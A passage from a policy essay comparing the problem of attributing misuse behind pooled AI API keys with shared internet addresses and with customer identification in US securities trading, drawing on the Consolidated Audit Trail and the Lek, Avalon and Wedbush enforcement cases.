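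The same reasoning applies to counts of suspicious requests. If OpenAI bases its organisation-wide suspensions on a raw count, it treats large apps much as websites treat shared addresses. To adjust the count for the number of users, a provider needs to know that number, and an intermediary that wants more lenient treatment has a reason to exaggerate it. The provider would therefore have to check the declared number against its own evidence, such as how traffic varies over the day or attempts to tell users apart by what they write.

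Providers could also adapt Cloudflare's comparison by checking whether they warn or suspend pooled keys more often than single-user keys with similar shares of confirmed misuse. This would show whether their rules penalise a key simply for having many users, and it wouldn't require identifying any end user.

### What does not carry over

An API customer has a contract with the API provider and can attach identifiers to its requests. The provider can ask the customer to remove abusers and suspend it if it refuses. Subscribers behind a shared internet address can't label their neighbours' traffic or find out who is sending spam, and most have never agreed to anything with the websites that restrict them. Their internet provider could do more, but websites usually have no contract with it either.

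Websites have an advantage over AI providers because their visitors connect to them directly. A site that distrusts an address can ask each visitor from it to log in or solve a CAPTCHA, and let through those who do. An AI provider normally can't do this with people using another company's app, so it depends on the app's operator to check them.

Holding an API customer responsible for its users is therefore fairer than holding a subscriber responsible for strangers in the same town. But this argument covers only the customer. A student using a tutoring app is in much the same position as the subscriber, because she didn't choose to share a key, can't see who else is using it and can't stop them.

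## Securities trading: what happens when customer identifiers are mandatory

US stockbrokers must report to regulators an identifier for the customer behind each order, in a set format, and regulators can fine those that get their reports wrong. The database that collects these reports took 14 years from proposal to completion, and its history gives some idea of what compulsory identifiers can achieve and what they cost.

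### What an exchange can see

Most investors can't send an order directly to a stock exchange. A broker that belongs to the exchange sends it for them under its own market participant identifier, a code that works much like a pooled API key. The exchange sees which broker sent the order but not which customer placed it.

This makes some kinds of manipulation hard to detect. In layering, a trader places many orders they don't intend to complete, so that demand looks higher or lower than it is, and cancels them once the price has moved. Nasdaq PHLX's *Letter of Acceptance, Waiver and Consent* (2019), a settlement between an exchange and the broker Lek Securities, describes a 54-second example from March 2012. A group of traders called Avalon offered 2,000 shares of a company at $14.28 when others were selling at $14.23. Avalon then placed 105 small buy orders at rising prices, and the highest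 bid rose from $14.20 to $14.27. Other traders bought Avalon's shares at $14.28, and Avalon cancelled 92 of its buy orders.

A trader with accounts at two brokers can place the sham orders through one and the real sale through the other, so each broker sees only half of the scheme. Spreading the orders over several exchanges hides the scheme further.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, looks for layering on behalf of many exchanges. Between November 2010 and July 2012 it checked exchanges one at a time and detected 5,538 cases at Lek. It then began comparing orders across exchanges and detected about 1.2 million more by June 2015, roughly 130 times as many per month. Much of the increase probably came from seeing orders on different exchanges together, though Avalon's traders may also have become busier. FINRA also detected 485,000 cases in which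 the sale went through Lek and the sham orders through another broker.

The broker Lek handled 0.07 per cent of the market's orders but 14.79 per cent of the sham cancellations, so regulators could tell that something was wrong there without identifying any trader. Finding out who was responsible was harder because its customer Avalon used a master-sub account, in which one customer opens an account and divides it among traders, who may divide their parts again, until the broker no longer knows who is trading. Avalon had begun as a sub-account at another broker, Genesis, with its own sub-accounts for traders in Russia and Ukraine. Genesis closed the main account in September 2010, and Avalon's traders moved to Lek the next month.

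### How the Consolidated Audit Trail links customers

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) records orders for US shares and listed options from the moment a broker receives them until they are completed or cancelled. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US market regulator, first proposed the system in 2010 (FINRA, 2026) and made the exchanges and FINRA build it. They reported that it was complete in July 2024.

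The SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) explains how the CAT links one person's accounts at several brokers. Suppose Nina has accounts at two brokers. Each broker gives her account a Firm Designated ID, a lasting code that appears in its reports of her orders. Each also hashes her social security number and sends the result to a separate part of the CAT. Both brokers get the same result, which the CAT transforms again into a customer ID that it attaches to the orders from both accounts. Regulators can then see all her orders together, but the brokers never learn the customer ID.

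The CAT also links the different numbers that firms give an order as they pass it along, so regulators can trace it through a chain of intermediaries.

The method depends on both brokers starting from the same number, which is simple for an American with a social security number. It may be less reliable for foreign companies. The CAT lists 143,793 of them, and about three quarters have neither a US employer number nor the international code for legal entities. They all have customer IDs, and the system's operators expect to be able to follow them across brokers. But a company could have two customer IDs if its brokers identified it differently.

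A master-sub account can still hide individual traders. For the CAT, a customer is the account holder or anyone else whose trading instructions the broker may accept, but a broker can report only the people it knows about. If it knows only the company that opened the account, all the traders using it may look like one customer, just as a class sharing a login would look like one user to an AI provider.

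### How accurate the reports are

The CAT's rules set limits on errors for each broker and for the system as a whole. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), FINRA closed its own older audit trail in September 2021, once the CAT met standards for accuracy and reliability.

A single broker can still misreport billions of trades. Reuters reported that Goldman Sachs would pay $1.45 million, partly for reporting 36.6 billion trades inaccurately over three years. That total equals only about 0.03 per cent of the 109 trillion events the CAT received in 2022 alone. AltsWire's *Goldman Sachs Fined $1.45 Million for Billions of Misreported Trades* attributes the errors to coding mistakes in fields such as counterparty instructions, so the case doesn't show how often brokers get customer identifiers wrong.

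Requiring an identifier can also leave unidentified customers out of the records. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Fines Firm for Options Reporting Failures* describes a firm that had to report large options positions through a separate system. The firm's software set aside positions in accounts without tax numbers, and the firm never reported them because nobody reviewed them.

### Wedbush and its anonymous traders

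The broker Wedbush Securities let about 50 trading firms send orders to exchanges under its code. The firms traded around 10 billion shares a month, and some had thousands of traders. The SEC's Market Access Rule, which mostly took effect in July 2011, requires a broker that shares its code to control the risks itself and to restrict access to people it has approved. The SEC (2014) found that Wedbush had given access to thousands of "essentially anonymous" foreign traders.

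Wedbush ran background checks on the people in charge of each customer firm but not on the traders. It usually left the firms to keep the lists of traders and didn't verify the names. Neither Wedbush nor its customers completed the section of the trader registration form for approving access. Some traders had several IDs. If a firm disabled a trader, Wedbush had no way to stop that person from getting a new ID through the same firm or another one. When OpenAI blocks a safety identifier, it depends on developers to stop the user from getting a new one.

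Wedbush also let customers change the settings meant to block illegal trades. It relied on emails in which the companies that supplied the trading software wrongly stated that only Wedbush controlled these settings.

Wedbush admitted breaking the law, paid a penalty of $2,447,043 and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The penalty comes to roughly $1 for every 74,000 shares traded during the violations, which lasted about 18 months. The division responsible was the most profitable part of its parent company.

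### Lek and the threat of losing access

Lek had far more warning than most intermediaries get, since regulators repeatedly asked it about Avalon by name. It acted quickly only when its own access was at risk. On July 23, 2013, the exchange BZX told Lek to stop the layering or face steps to end its access. BZX detected 1,247 possible cases that day, none six days later, and only 16 over the following year. After that, layering began to increase again. Avalon also continued to manipulate options prices on other exchanges. The threat worked while Lek took it seriously, which suggests that a provider may have to repeat or enforce such a threat for a lasting effect.

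The SEC sued, and Lek Securities agreed to pay a $1 million penalty plus $525,892 in profits and interest, according to WealthBriefing's *US brokers to pay for helping Ukrainian market manipulation*. Its owner, Samuel Lek, agreed to pay $420,000. FINRA and the exchanges fined the firm another $900,000 and barred Samuel Lek from the industry for life, according to FinanceFeeds' *FINRA and major Exchanges fine Lek Securities*. A court ordered Avalon and the two men behind it to pay $7.5 million each, according to FX News Group's *SEC secures final judgment against Avalon in market manipulation case*.

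The conduct in both cases took place before brokers began reporting to the CAT, so the cases can't show whether the CAT would have exposed these traders sooner.

### Removing names but keeping the link

The CAT now holds much less personal information than the SEC first planned. In 2020 the SEC stopped requiring social security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it stopped requiring names, addresses and birth years for most Americans. The SEC's *Exemption From The Requirement To Report Certain Personally Identifiable Information* (2025) warns that thieves could use such details to impersonate customers and get into their accounts. In January 2026 the SEC extended the change to everyone, including companies, and approved deleting the details already stored.

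A regulator who wants a customer's name now has to ask the broker, using the Firm Designated ID. This is similar to OpenAI's arrangement with developers. Regulators also still use "blue sheets", an older system of requests to brokers that returns names and unprotected tax numbers, so removing these details from the CAT doesn't remove them from regulators' files.

The Financial Information Forum, an industry group, objected that the hashed social security numbers remain vulnerable. There are only a billion possible numbers, so someone who obtained the hashes could quickly test them all. Adding a secret before hashing is harder here than for a single AI app, because all brokers would have to use the same secret for their hashes to match, and a leak at any broker would expose it.

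The CAT's operators replied that they have to keep the hashes because otherwise they couldn't tell whether a customer already had an ID, and every new report would create another one. They store the hashes in an isolated database that few employees can access. The SEC accepted this.

SIFMA, the brokers' trade association, was also concerned that once a regulator knows who is behind a customer ID, it could in theory follow all of that person's trading indefinitely, without any evidence of wrongdoing. The SEC answered that the CAT's rules on access and logging should prevent regulators from using the IDs for other purposes. These rules limit what an honest regulator can do, but they don't remove the ability to track someone this way.

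### What the system costs

In 2016 the SEC estimated that the CAT would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The budget for 2025 was over $248 million. The plan was based on about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the CAT received 154 trillion events in 2024. Savings brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million, still almost three times the estimate. Markets Media's *SEC Deletes CAT Data Older than Three Years* (2026) reports that one of the savings came from deleting old records.

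Most of the budget goes on recording and processing what customers do, and a fairly small part goes on identifying them. The Financial Information Forum cited a figure of about $35.5 million for the customer database in 2025, or 14 per cent of the budget.

The CAT has also faced years of litigation. In July 2025, a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's 2023 decision on how to fund it, according to Mondaq's *The CAT's Ninth Life*. Another lawsuit disputes the SEC's authority to require the CAT at all, and a new challenge to its funding followed in March 2026.

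Even so, the main parties want to keep the CAT. Corso (2026), in *SEC Urged To Adopt CAT To Fix Market Surveillance Tool*, quotes the exchanges as saying there is "no realistic fallback". SIFMA's *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* criticises its privacy risks and cost overruns but asks the SEC to take it over rather than close it. On November 20, 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed to take over the CAT and fund it with money from Congress. Brokers would report substantially the same information as now. According to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*, the proposal would replace the error limits with a duty to correct mistakes and follow written procedures for doing so.

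### What AI providers would need

AI providers have only parts of this system.

| | US securities trading | AI requests |
|---|---|---|
| Common format | Brokers report the same fields to one specification | OpenAI and Anthropic use different fields with different length limits |
| Shared linking body | The CAT can recognise one customer at several brokers | Each provider sees only its own traffic, and apps may hash the same address differently |
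| Audits | Regulators inspect brokers and can require an outside review | A provider can ask questions or make test purchases |
| Fines | Regulators can fine a broker for inaccurate reports | A provider can suspend a customer or close its account |

Unlike closing an API account, a fine doesn't cut off innocent customers. Fines also let regulators punish careless reporting before anyone proves it hid a crime. ThinkAdvisor (2026) counted 35 FINRA cases over trade reporting in 2025, with fines totaling about $5.9 million, or roughly $170,000 per case on average.

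The credential proposals described earlier could give providers two things they lack, a common format and an issuer that the intermediary doesn't control. But personhood credentials deliberately prevent services from linking the same person's pseudonyms, which is the opposite of what the CAT does. The proposals also don't provide for anyone to inspect intermediaries or fine those that report false users.

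A linking body for AI could probably cost less than the CAT if it stored only identifiers and confirmed violations and left the prompts with the providers. It would still record who had broken the rules at which services, and a mistaken record could affect someone at other providers too. The privacy objection would also be stronger than in securities trading, because prompts can reveal much more about a person than their investments do.

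Mandatory reporting would work best for app developers, gateways and agent platforms that operate under their real names. Regulators could fine Lek for Avalon's trading because Lek was a registered broker with an office in New York. A relay that opens thousands of accounts under false names has no registration to lose, and a regulator would first have to find out who runs it.
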